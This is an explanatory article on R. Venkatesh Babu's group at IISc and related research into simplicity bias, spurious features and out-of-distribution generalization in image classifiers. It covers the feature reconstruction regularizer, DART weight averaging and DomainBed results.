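# R. Venkatesh Babu's research on simplicity bias, spurious features and robust generalization

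## Babu's group and the problem of classifiers that fail when the data change

R. Venkatesh Babu is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where he chairs the Department of Computational and Data Sciences and leads the Vision and AI Lab, formerly the Video Analytics Lab. Part of the lab's research concerns a common failure of image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier can be nearly perfect on new pictures that resemble its training pictures and still make many errors when the lighting, background or style changes. Babu and his co-authors have tried to explain why this happens and proposed training methods that reduce it.

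A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In-domain accuracy is measured on new data of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-domain (OOD) accuracy is measured on data of a different kind. The gap between them can be large, and in-domain tests do not reveal it.

### The people and their reasons

Babu earned his doctorate at the same institute, held research posts in Norway, France and Singapore, spent a couple of years in industry and joined the faculty in August 2010. His staff page, *R. Venkatesh Babu*, lists computer vision and deep learning as his research interests. The lab also works on counting people in crowds, estimating human poses and editing images. Three papers contain most of its work on distribution shift. Sravanti Addepalli, who won a Google PhD Fellowship in 2020 while at the lab, is first or joint first author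 of all three.

The earliest of the three papers was a joint project with Google Research India. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues first released it in 2022 as *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, then presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023 as *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Two of the Google co-authors, Praneeth Netrapalli and Prateek Jain, had already worked on simplicity bias at Microsoft Research, where they co-wrote *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The other two papers came from Babu's lab. One, from 2023, presents DART, which averages the weights of models trained on different data. The other, from 2024, is about transferring the robustness of CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and texts,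 to a smaller classifier.

The papers' stated motives are practical. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that works well in normal weather but may perform poorly in snow, with disastrous results. In *DART*, Jain, Addepalli and colleagues begin by saying that generalization is crucial for deploying neural networks safely in the real world. Their example is a surveillance system, which has to work at all times of day and when something blocks part of the view, even though it may be impossible to collect training data for every such condition.

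In February 2020, Babu spoke to the Deccan Herald about a different kind of failure, caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause an error. His group had added computed noise to a picture of a hummingbird. People still saw a hummingbird, but the network classified it as a gibbon. Babu said such errors would matter in satellite pictures of an enemy airfield and in street signs read by autonomous vehicles, and explained that his group attacks its own models to build "a more robust system". Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Where Deep Networks fail, and how we can save*, give a similar example from the same period of the lab's work, in which an attacker makes a car read a speed limit of 35 as 85.

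The three papers are about natural distribution shift, such as snow, which visibly changes the whole picture regardless of how the network works. An adversarial attacker instead searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, usually one that people cannot see. Resistance to such attacks therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will cope with snow, and vice versa.

### Spurious features and simple features

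A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define the class. In the ImageNet photograph dataset, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite these examples from earlier research in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They also cite networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens visible in the X-ray scans. The tokens were specific to particular hospitals, so such a network becomes less accurate on scans from elsewhere.

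Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive features and neglect more complex ones. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If all examples of one class have low values and all examples of the other have high values, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four cuts. This definition suits data that an experimenter has built. Photographs have no such count because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The claim that a background is simpler than a bird is therefore reasonable but based on intuition.

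Simple features and spurious features are not the same. Colour is a simple feature, and a perfectly valid one for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The fisherman is a spurious feature of the tench, but a human figure is hardly simpler to recognize than a fish. Shah and colleagues hypothesized that the spurious features networks pick up are simple ones. Where this holds, networks that prefer simple features will also prefer spurious ones, so a method that weakens simplicity bias should improve OOD accuracy. Elsewhere, there is less reason to expect a gain.

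Addepalli and colleagues illustrate the problem with swans and bears. If the training set contains only white swans and black bears, colour and shape each predict the class perfectly, so a network that uses only colour will make no errors on a test set of the same kind. But it will misclassify every black swan and polar bear, which a network that uses shape would classify correctly.

Shape and colour fit the training labels equally well here, which is why the group regards such data as the toughest setting for OOD generalization. They therefore aim for a classifier that uses both properties, rather than one that identifies which is correct. Such a classifier may still misclassify the black swan, because shape and colour point to different answers. But unlike the colour-only network, it has some evidence for the right answer and grounds for lower confidence. Shah and colleagues list misplaced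 confidence among the harms of simplicity bias, because a network that relies on one feature remains confident even when every other feature contradicts its answer.

### How strong the bias can be

To measure the bias, Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. In one dataset, a single coordinate separates the two classes with one cut, and every other coordinate needs four. After training, they randomized some of the coordinates so that these carried no information about the label. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple coordinate was randomized, but randomizing all the complex ones left even the logits, the class scores before their conversion into probabilities, essentially unchanged, even with 249 complex features and one simple feature. The networks had the capacity to learn the complex features, since they reached 100%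 accuracy with the same amount of data when the simple feature was removed.

The same thing happened with images. The authors stacked handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on top of photographs from CIFAR-10, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

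There is also a proof for a network with one hidden layer. One of the data's *d* coordinates is simple, one is complex and the rest are noise. After training, each of the *k* hidden units has a weight on the simple coordinate close to 2/√*k* in size. Its weight on the complex coordinate is at most of order 1/(√(*dk*) log *d*), so it has barely changed from its random starting value. The weight on the simple coordinate is therefore larger by a factor of at least about √*d*.

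The bias can also lower in-domain accuracy, which is perhaps more surprising. When the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and the complex features always did, small fully connected networks still relied on the simple one, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. An extensive search over training settings did not change this.

These experiments also connect natural shift to adversarial attacks. A small change to one feature can fool a classifier that relies on it alone, whereas an attacker would have to disturb many features at once to fool a classifier that used them all. In the stacked pictures, 99.3% of the attack's perturbation budget went into the digit. Neither combining several independently trained networks nor training on adversarial examples made the networks use the complex features.

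It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary photographs. The datasets are artificial, and in most of them the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, which is rare in practice. The authors present the wider relevance of their results as a conjecture.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

In research on more realistic shifts, the problem was instead that nobody could say whether the proposed remedies worked, because papers used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. Many of the remedies belonged to domain generalization, where a model trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and must do well on a kind it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare the methods under the same conditions. Babu's group uses five of the seven datasets in its first release,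 leaving out the two made of altered MNIST digits.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM accuracy, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | ERM accuracy, Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 67.5% | 66.5% |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 47.2% | 46.1% |
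| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 41.2% | 40.9% |

Researchers train a classifier on all domains but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every domain. A dataset's score is the average result across these tests. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimizes the average error on them.

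Model selection, the choice of settings such as the learning rate, is normally based on scores on held-back data of the same kind as the test data. That would defeat the purpose here, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. The first holds back part of each training domain and selects on that, and Babu's group follows this rule in the ICLR paper. The second leaves out each training domain in turn. The third uses the test domain, and they included it only for comparison. The choice of rule matters, since on Terra Incognita ERM rose from 47.2% to 52.7% just because the settings were picked with test-domain data.

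The authors trained 45,900 networks under these rules to compare ERM with eight specialized methods. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. When the authors selected models using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They suspected that a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes during training) and careful tuning explained ERM's results, and acknowledged that other methods might also benefit from these changes. ERM's score of 47% on wildlife pictures suggests that it does not handle distribution shift well, but the comparison raised the standard for later claims of improvement, including those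 from Babu's group.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the benchmark. They reasoned that somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few, and they thought that medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities would make better tests. DomainBed also does not record which features are simple or spurious, so a higher score does not by itself show that a method has reduced simplicity bias.

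### The puzzle in 2022

Work published in 2022 suggested why ordinary training was so hard to beat. A network can be divided into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, the final linear layer, which turns the features into class scores. Shah and colleagues had looked only at the head's output, but Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the backbone.

Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in all but 240 (5%) of the 4,795 training pictures. They trained networks on this set and on variants of it, then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies worst. They repeated the test with the background replaced by plain grey.

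| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it failed badly on such images. Yet it recognized the birds themselves almost as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds. Its backbone had learned to recognize the birds, but its head gave too much weight to the background. However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of what they had learned about birds may have come from there.

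The authors therefore used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, this time without pretraining. When the digit on top predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as expected from the earlier work. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the features of the same backbone, using a small set in which digit and label were unrelated. The new classifier did well when the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing. When the lower half was a car or a truck, it did well only if the training data had contained some exceptions. With the digit right 99% or 95% of the time, the vehicle could be recovered with nearly the best possible accuracy. The two findings are thus compatible, since the backbone can lack complex features when the simple feature is both perfectly predictive and far simpler, but otherwise usually contains them.

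This suggested a remedy that takes little computation, which is to keep the backbone and retrain the head on a small set where the spurious correlation does not hold. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues reported results that supported this view in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). For domain generalization, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, likewise concluded that ERM already learns sufficient features, and that retraining the last layer on a little data from the new domain would give excellent results. Both remedies require data that the maker of a classifier may not have. The first requires examples that break the correlation, so the maker must know what the correlation is. The second requires labelled data from the new domain, which a car that has never driven in snow would not have for snowy roads.

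It also remained unclear why the head should neglect complex features that the backbone supplies. In theory, when a linear layer can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, and one would expect such a boundary to use every informative feature. To explain the neglect, Addepalli and colleagues proposed the feature replication hypothesis, according to which the backbone holds many copies of the simple features and few of the complex ones. They also set a stricter condition for the remedy, that it should work with the original training data alone.

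## Repeated simple features and the regularizer against them

The feature replication hypothesis concerns the units in the backbone's last layer, each of which supplies one number to the head. Addepalli and colleagues imagine a network with 512 such units, 462 tracking colour and 50 tracking shape. They argue that the more units track a feature, the more weight the maximum-margin solution gives it. Such a network could therefore detect the shape of a black swan and still classify the bird by its colour.

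### Why copies gain weight

A linear head multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds the results. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector *w* for which every training example *x* with label *y* satisfies *y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1. The nearest examples lie 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary, so the shortest vector gives the widest margin.

Suppose the head puts a total weight *a* on a feature. If only one unit holds the feature, this adds *a*² to the squared length of *w*. If *d* units hold identical copies, the head can give each a weight of *a*/*d*, which adds only *a*²/*d*. The shortest vector therefore puts more weight on the copied feature, even when the other feature predicts the label just as well.

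The paper works this out for a toy case with two features, each equal to the label plus uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Either feature separates the classes perfectly, and without copies each has a maximum-margin weight of 1. When one feature has *d* copies, the maximum-margin weight is 2/(*d*+1) on each of the *d*+1 units (Claim 3.1). With five copies, the copied feature has a total weight of 5/3 and the other feature has 1/3.

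Both sets of weights classify all the training data correctly, but their error rates differ once the data change. The rates below are calculated from Claim 3.1, not measured in experiments.

| Test data | Error with weights 5/3 and 1/3 | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copied feature centred on zero for both classes | 30% | 0% |
| Copied feature points to the wrong class | 100% | 50% |
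| Other feature points to the wrong class | 0% | 50% |

In a test example of class +1, the copied feature *x*₁ lies anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the other feature *x*₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The head errs when 5*x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative. This happens with probability 0.5 − *x*₂/5, which averages 0.3 and gives the 30% error rate. With more copies, the error rate approaches 50%.

Equal weights are therefore better if the copied feature fails, but if the other feature fails, they reduce the classifier's accuracy from perfect to chance.

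### Evidence from coloured digits

To look for repeated features in a trained network, the authors used a version of Coloured MNIST in which ones appear on red and fives on green. They trained a small convolutional network with 32 units in its last layer, and counted a unit as a colour or shape feature if its correlation with that property exceeded 0.9. They found 26 colour units and 4 shape units. The network's output had a correlation of 0.81 with colour and 0.61 with shape. Accuracy was 99.9% in-domain but 59.1% on test images with random colours.

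The authors stress that colour had more copies than shape even though it predicted the label less well, because the ranges of red and green overlapped. But the overlap was small. If they drew colours uniformly from the two ranges, only about 3% of training pictures had an ambiguous colour, so the experiment is close to one in which both features predict the label perfectly.

Counting units also tests only part of the theory. The argument about margins assumes that all units have the same scale, but a single unit with values √5 times as large would reduce the weight norm needed for a given margin as much as five copies do. The head's preference should therefore depend on the units' scale as well as their number. Only the toy experiment varied the number of copies, so the link between copies and weights in real networks is plausible but not established.

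### Rebuilding the features from the logits

Their remedy, the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

*L*(FRR) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *T*(*W*ᵀ*f*(*x*))‖

In this formula, *f*(*x*) is the list of features, *W* contains the head's weights, and *W*ᵀ*f*(*x*) are the logits. *T* is a decoder, normally a single linear layer, that reconstructs the features from the logits. The penalty is the reconstruction error.

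If the logits depended on colour alone, the decoder could rebuild the colour units but not the shape units, and the penalty would stay high. The head can lower it only by making the logits depend on shape too. Extra copies of colour do not change this, because a decoder that can rebuild one colour unit can rebuild them all. With the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty is the error on the worst-rebuilt unit, so 4 shape units count as much as 26 colour units. The ℓ1 norm, however, adds up the errors on all units, which gives the copies an advantage again. The authors allowed both norms in their DomainBed experiments.

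Proposition 3.2 in the paper supports the ℓ∞ version. It states that in the toy case, minimizing the penalty makes the combined weight of the repeated feature's copies equal to the weight of the other feature. The proof in the 2022 version does not quite match this statement. The proposition takes the largest squared error among the units for each example and averages it over examples, whereas the proof minimizes the largest of the units' average squared errors, which can be smaller. The proof also omits the average of *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 because both features contain the label.

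The conclusion still holds. With one logit and a linear decoder, the average squared errors on the two features add up to at least 1/12, so the larger average is at least 1/24. The average of the largest error is therefore also at least 1/24. Only equal weights reach 1/24 on both measures. But this result applies only to the penalty, and training combines the penalty with the classification loss, which still favours the copied feature.

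Training has two stages after an ordinary ERM run. In FRR-L, the authors freeze the backbone and retrain the head together with its decoder. In FRR-FLFT (fixed linear fine-tuning), they freeze the head and decoder and train the backbone with the same penalty. If the head were not frozen, the backbone could lower the penalty by producing only copies of one simple feature, which are easy to rebuild from the logits. This would make the simplicity bias worse. When the frozen head already uses shape, losing shape features would raise the backbone's training loss.

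On Coloured MNIST, FRR-L alone raised OOD accuracy from 59.1% to 64.9%. The output's correlation with colour fell to 0.71 and its correlation with shape rose to 0.65, so colour still had more influence than shape.

### Results on paired images and DomainBed

A harder test was MNIST-CIFAR-10, which extends the digit-and-vehicle pictures of Shah and colleagues to ten classes. Each class pairs one digit with one type of CIFAR-10 photograph. Separate backbones process the digit and the photograph, and each passes 512 features to a shared head. To measure how well the classifier does from the photograph alone, the authors replaced the digit's features with their average over all digits.

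| Training | Accuracy from the photograph alone |
|---|---|
| ERM | 51.9% |
| ERM, then head retrained without FRR | 52.7% |
| ERM, then FRR-L | 59.1% |
| FRR-L, then backbone trained without FRR | 63.7% |
| FRR-L, then all layers trained with FRR | 62.1% |
| FRR-L, then FRR-FLFT | 68.1% |
| Digits shuffled, so that only photographs predict the label | 88.5% |

The ERM backbone contained more information than its head used. Retraining the head on pictures with shuffled digits brought accuracy from the photograph to 65.1%. FRR-L achieved about half of that improvement without such pictures. The comparison also supports freezing the head, which added six points in the second stage. The full method was still 20 points below a classifier that had to learn from the photographs.

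This experiment tests the regularizer more than the hypothesis, because its design gives each half of the picture 512 units. It also makes the digit uninformative rather than misleading, as in the first row of the toy table, where equal weights do best.

The DomainBed benchmark is more realistic, and the authors used it without domain labels. They also combined FRR with SWAD, a method that averages a model's weights over many steps of one training run.

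| Dataset | ERM | ERM + FRR-L | ERM + both stages | SWAD | SWAD + FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.6% | 70.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.7% | 66.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

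FRR's average gain of 3.5 points over ERM was large for this benchmark but uneven across datasets. The gain was 8.0 points on Terra Incognita, 4.2 on DomainNet (the paper's text swaps these two datasets) and 0.1 on VLCS. With SWAD, most of the improvement again came from Terra Incognita, and results on two datasets were slightly worse. The comparison also favoured FRR somewhat, since the authors searched over eight random settings for FRR but used recommended settings for the other methods. Another ERM result in the appendix reaches 47.8% on Terra Incognita, which would reduce the gain there to 6.3 points.

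The main figures appear to have stayed the same through peer review. The abstract of the ICLR version by Addepalli and colleagues repeats the earlier claim that gains reach up to 15% on semi-synthetic data. Netrapalli's slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, which date from after the paper's acceptance, give the same counts of 26 and 4 units and the same DomainBed averages of 63.3% and 67.9%.

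### Where balancing can fail

The theory assumes that both features are valid, and the method cannot check this. It pushes the head to use whatever features the backbone contains. If the feature with many copies is valid and the rare feature is spurious, FRR moves the weights in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the toy table.

Netrapalli lists two further conditions. The backbone must contain relatively diverse features, since FRR-L cannot use features the backbone lacks. The valid and spurious features must also vary somewhat independently within a class. If every swan's colour could be worked out from its shape, a decoder could rebuild both from either one, and the penalty would not push the head to use both.

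The number of logits also limits FRR-L, because a linear decoder that receives *k* logits can rebuild at most *k* independent directions among the features. The ResNet-50 used for DomainBed has 2,048 features. VLCS has only five classes, and FRR-L did worse than ERM on it. But the number of classes cannot fully explain the results, because Terra Incognita has only ten and gained the most. A more powerful decoder does not help. On three of the datasets, a two-layer decoder averaged 67.6% after FRR-L, against 69.3% for the linear one. The authors suggest that the stronger decoder needs less information from the logits, so it constrains the head less.

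The penalty also rewards the head for retaining irrelevant features. The authors rely on the initial ERM run to teach the backbone features relevant to the task, and acknowledge that they have not explored what happens when some features are severely irrelevant. This matters in practice because a backbone pretrained on ImageNet can represent many features unrelated to wildlife.

### Removing simple features instead

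Other groups have taken a more aggressive approach. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attach a small auxiliary network to a middle layer and train it to predict the label from the features there. They then freeze the auxiliary network and change the layers below it until its predictions are spread evenly over all classes. Alternating these steps erases features that are easy to extract early on, so the network can learn others. They report relative gains of 3.2% on BAR, which has pictures of human actions with misleading backgrounds, and about 11% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet models had misclassified.

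A simple feature may be the best one available, as Tiwari and Shenoy note, so they use validation error to decide how much the sieve should erase. This works best if some validation pictures break the spurious correlation. If they are all just like the training pictures, a classifier that uses the background will also do well in validation.

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023) define spurious features as simple features that are reasonably correlated with the label. They first train a simple model, such as a linear classifier or a shallow network, and then train the main model with a penalty on conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the two models' predictions share once the true label is known. Conditioning on the label is necessary because two good classifiers will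 often agree anyway.

They checked the premise on Waterbirds, where a shallow network identified backgrounds with 78.4% accuracy but bird types with only 60.4%. The method did well when a simple feature was misleading. In their version of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the OOD test pictures, and a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a perfect shape classifier would score 75%. On the OOD test, ERM scored 16.4% and the new method scored 68.9%. On tumour images from an unseen hospital, the new method scored 77.9% and ERM 66.5%, although results varied by several points between runs.

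The definition does not fit every dataset. In the CelebA face dataset, where the task is to predict hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, Vasudeva and colleagues found that the two were about equally complex, and their method gave little improvement. They warn that reducing simplicity bias is not always desirable. The sieve and this penalty can both help more than FRR when the simple feature points to the wrong class, but they are also riskier when that feature is the right one to use.

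Other attempts target the backbone more directly. Netrapalli describes DAFT, which trains the head on adversarial examples and then distils the result by training a new model to imitate it. The idea is that copied features are often fragile. A small adversarial perturbation reduced the accuracy of a colour-based classifier from 99% to 53%, but that of a shape-based one only to 85%. DAFT averaged 66.9% on DomainBed, and 68.4% when combined with FRR. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2025), a workshop paper with the same main title as the slides, penalizes correlations between neurons, which would act on the copying itself.

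### When simplicity bias helps

More recently, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) treated simplicity bias as an assumption that suits some tasks and not others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, they changed the bias by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Most networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The researchers instead learned a new function for each dataset, adjusting it until networks trained with it did better on held-out data.

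On four standard image classification datasets, the learned functions hardly improved on ReLU, and some closely resembled a widely used smooth variant. But on 16 tabular datasets, functions that favoured more complex solutions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. Simplicity bias therefore seems well suited to in-domain image classification, which helps explain why ordinary training is hard to improve on there. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that its role differs even among image tasks, and proposes a frequency-based measure of this bias that does not require specially built datasets.

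Teney and colleagues also trained networks on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. With ReLU, the networks used only the digits, and their accuracy from photographs was at the chance level of 10%. A different activation function shifted them towards the photographs. They conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. But with enough training, the networks returned to relying mainly on the simple features, so training matters too. Finding the function that favoured photographs also required validation data in which only the photographs predicted the label. Retraining the head on balanced data has the same drawback.

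The amount of training data also affects whether the bias is harmful. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a network as a compressor that minimizes the length of its description of the training labels. With a solution *p*, this description takes *L*(*p*) + *N*·*D*(*p*) bits, where *L* is the length of the description of the solution itself, *N* the number of training examples and *D* the average number of extra bits per label due to imperfect predictions. A more complex solution has a larger *L* but may have a smaller *D*, in which case it gives the shorter total description when *N* exceeds the increase in *L* divided by the decrease in *D*.

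If a simple spurious feature predicts the label less well than a complex valid one, more data will eventually lead the network to favour the valid feature. If both predict the label perfectly, the difference in *D* is zero and no amount of data is enough, which agrees with the extreme bias that Shah and colleagues observed. If the spurious feature is the complex one, more data can lead the network away from a simple valid feature.

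Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with two spurious features, a simple colour and a complex set of watermarks. They estimated *L* from how much data a network needed to learn each feature. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976. The theory treats features as separate alternatives, but the networks moved gradually from one to another, and features in ordinary photographs overlap and interact.

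The watermark case is more troubling for FRR. A network with limited data would use the digit's shape and largely ignore the watermark, as desired. But if the backbone had picked up some trace of the watermark, the reconstruction penalty would push the head to use it.

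## DART: averaging the weights of models trained on different data

FRR can only rebalance features that the backbone already has. DART (Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training) averages the weights of networks trained on different data, with the aim of giving the backbone a wider range of features.

The idea came from an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Jain and colleagues compared three kinds of data augmentation. Cutout blanks out a square, CutMix replaces a patch with part of another picture, and AutoAugment changes colours and geometry. In mixed training, a single network is trained on all three, with one chosen at random for each picture. The ensemble averages the outputs of three specialist networks, each trained on one augmentation.

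| Training | Unaltered test pictures | Cutout | CutMix | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 78.5% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 58.3% |
| Cutout | 78.0% | 74.6% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| CutMix | 80.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 61.2% |
| AutoAugment | 79.2% | 71.3% | 61.0% | 73.9% |
| Mixed training | 81.4% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| Ensemble of three specialists | 83.6% | 79.2% | 73.2% | 73.9% |

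Mixed training beat training with any one augmentation on unaltered pictures, and the ensemble did even better. But the ensemble has to run three networks on every picture, and it had no advantage on the CutMix and AutoAugment tests. DART is an attempt to get the ensemble's benefit from one network.

### When weights can be averaged

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Weight averaging instead averages their parameters, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. However, the averaged network can fail completely. For example, a network with two hidden units can return its input *x* by computing ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*). Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the outputs. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it always outputs zero, whereas averaging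 their outputs still gives *x*.

Real networks have the same problem. In *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of independently trained image classifiers. The individual networks had accuracies of 73% to 81%, but the averaged networks reached only 1% to 45%, even after an attempt to match corresponding units.

Whether averaging works depends on the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. A loss basin is a connected region of low loss. Two networks θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the line αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. Their average is the midpoint of this line, so it also has low loss. Networks that share enough early training are usually connected in this way. Wolfe explains in *Model Merging* that networks fine-tuned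 from the same pretrained weights usually are too.

Averaging also helps only if the networks differ. *Lookaround Optimizer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict between this diversity and locality. SWAD favours locality by averaging weights from one stretch of a single run, where validation loss is low. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) averages weights from several independent runs, which favours diversity. DART starts its branches from shared weights, trains them separately for a while, and then averages them.

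### The training procedure

On CIFAR-100, training lasts 600 epochs, or passes through the data:

1. Train one network with mixed augmentation for the first 300 epochs.
2. Make *M* = 3 copies, called branches, and train each with a different augmentation.
3. After λ = 50 epochs, average the branches' weights: θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/3.
4. Restart all three branches from θ, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until epoch 600.

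Each branch processes a third as many images per epoch as a single network would, so total computation is about the same as for ordinary training. The last weight average is the final classifier.

For DomainBed, the branches start from ImageNet-pretrained weights instead of a shared training phase, and they specialize in domains. Datasets with three training domains use four branches. One trains on all the domains equally, and each of the others takes half its data from one domain and the rest from the other two. Jain and colleagues found that this worked better than giving each branch a single domain, because the domains differ so much. They average the branches' weights every 1,000 steps.

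The timing of the averaging matters because the branches drift apart as they train. In one test, the branches split from a shared network after 50 epochs and were averaged only once, with the learning rate kept at 0.1 throughout. The later they were averaged, the worse the averaged model was, and at epoch 500 its accuracy was 0%.

This test was demanding because a high learning rate changes the weights a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging networks trained separately for 10,000 steps (about 26 epochs) at a learning rate of 0.1 produced a worse network, while at lower rates the average was better than the individual networks. DART splits the network when its learning rate has fallen by half. In DART's experiments, accuracy was stable for any averaging interval between 10 and 80 epochs, and averaging from the start of training lowered accuracy by only 0.22 points. But leaving out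 the intermediate averages sharply lowered accuracy on Office-Home, even though all the branches had started from the same pretrained weights.

### Why averaging might suppress noise

To explain DART's benefits, Jain and colleagues adapt a simplified model of learning by Shen and colleagues (2022). Each picture has two patches. One patch contains one of *K* useful features, whose sign gives the label, and the other contains random noise. A small network can fit a training picture by learning its useful feature or by memorizing its noise. The network's weights end up as a sum of the features it has learned and the noise it has memorized.

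A feature that every branch has learned keeps its full strength in the average. If the memorized noise is independent across *m* branches, averaging reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √*m*, which is about 1.7 for three branches. But a useful feature that only one of the three branches has learned also shrinks, to a third of its strength, so averaging alone does not preserve features specific to one branch.

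The authors prove three propositions about learning times:

- **Proposition 1** is about rare features, which ordinary training learns slowly. If there are as many branches as features, and each branch's augmentation turns every feature into a different one, the averaged network learns all the features in a time proportional to *K*, however rare they were originally.
- **Proposition 2** is about averaging once, at the end of training. If the noise is independent across branches, the averaged network takes *m* times as long to learn a noise pattern as a single network does.
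- **Proposition 3** is about averaging partway through and restarting from the result, which delays the learning of noise further. The authors put the extra factor at no less than about *n*σ₀/σ, where *n* is the number of training examples, σ₀ the scale of the initial weights and σ the scale of the noise.

In the proof of Proposition 3, Jain and colleagues mistakenly divide the standard deviation of the noise by *m* when they average it. Because the noise is independent, they should divide by √*m*. Correcting this divides the extra factor by √*m* in the case they use for their lower bound. The correction matters little if *n* is large.

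The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. The DART paper justifies it by the differences between the augmentations, and notes that it does not hold for SWAD because weights from nearby steps of one run have similar noise. But DART's branches also share a history, since they begin as copies of one network and restart from the same average every 50 epochs. If the noise in any two of the *m* branches has correlation *r*, averaging multiplies its variance by (1 + (*m*−1)*r*)/*m*. With three branches and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls by a factor of only 1.2.

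Measurements of a very similar method suggest that the branches do become alike. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues matched corresponding units and found that the features of networks averaged during training were 88% to 99% similar, compared with 31% to 63% for independent networks. Some of this similarity must come from valid features, so it does not directly measure how correlated the noise is.

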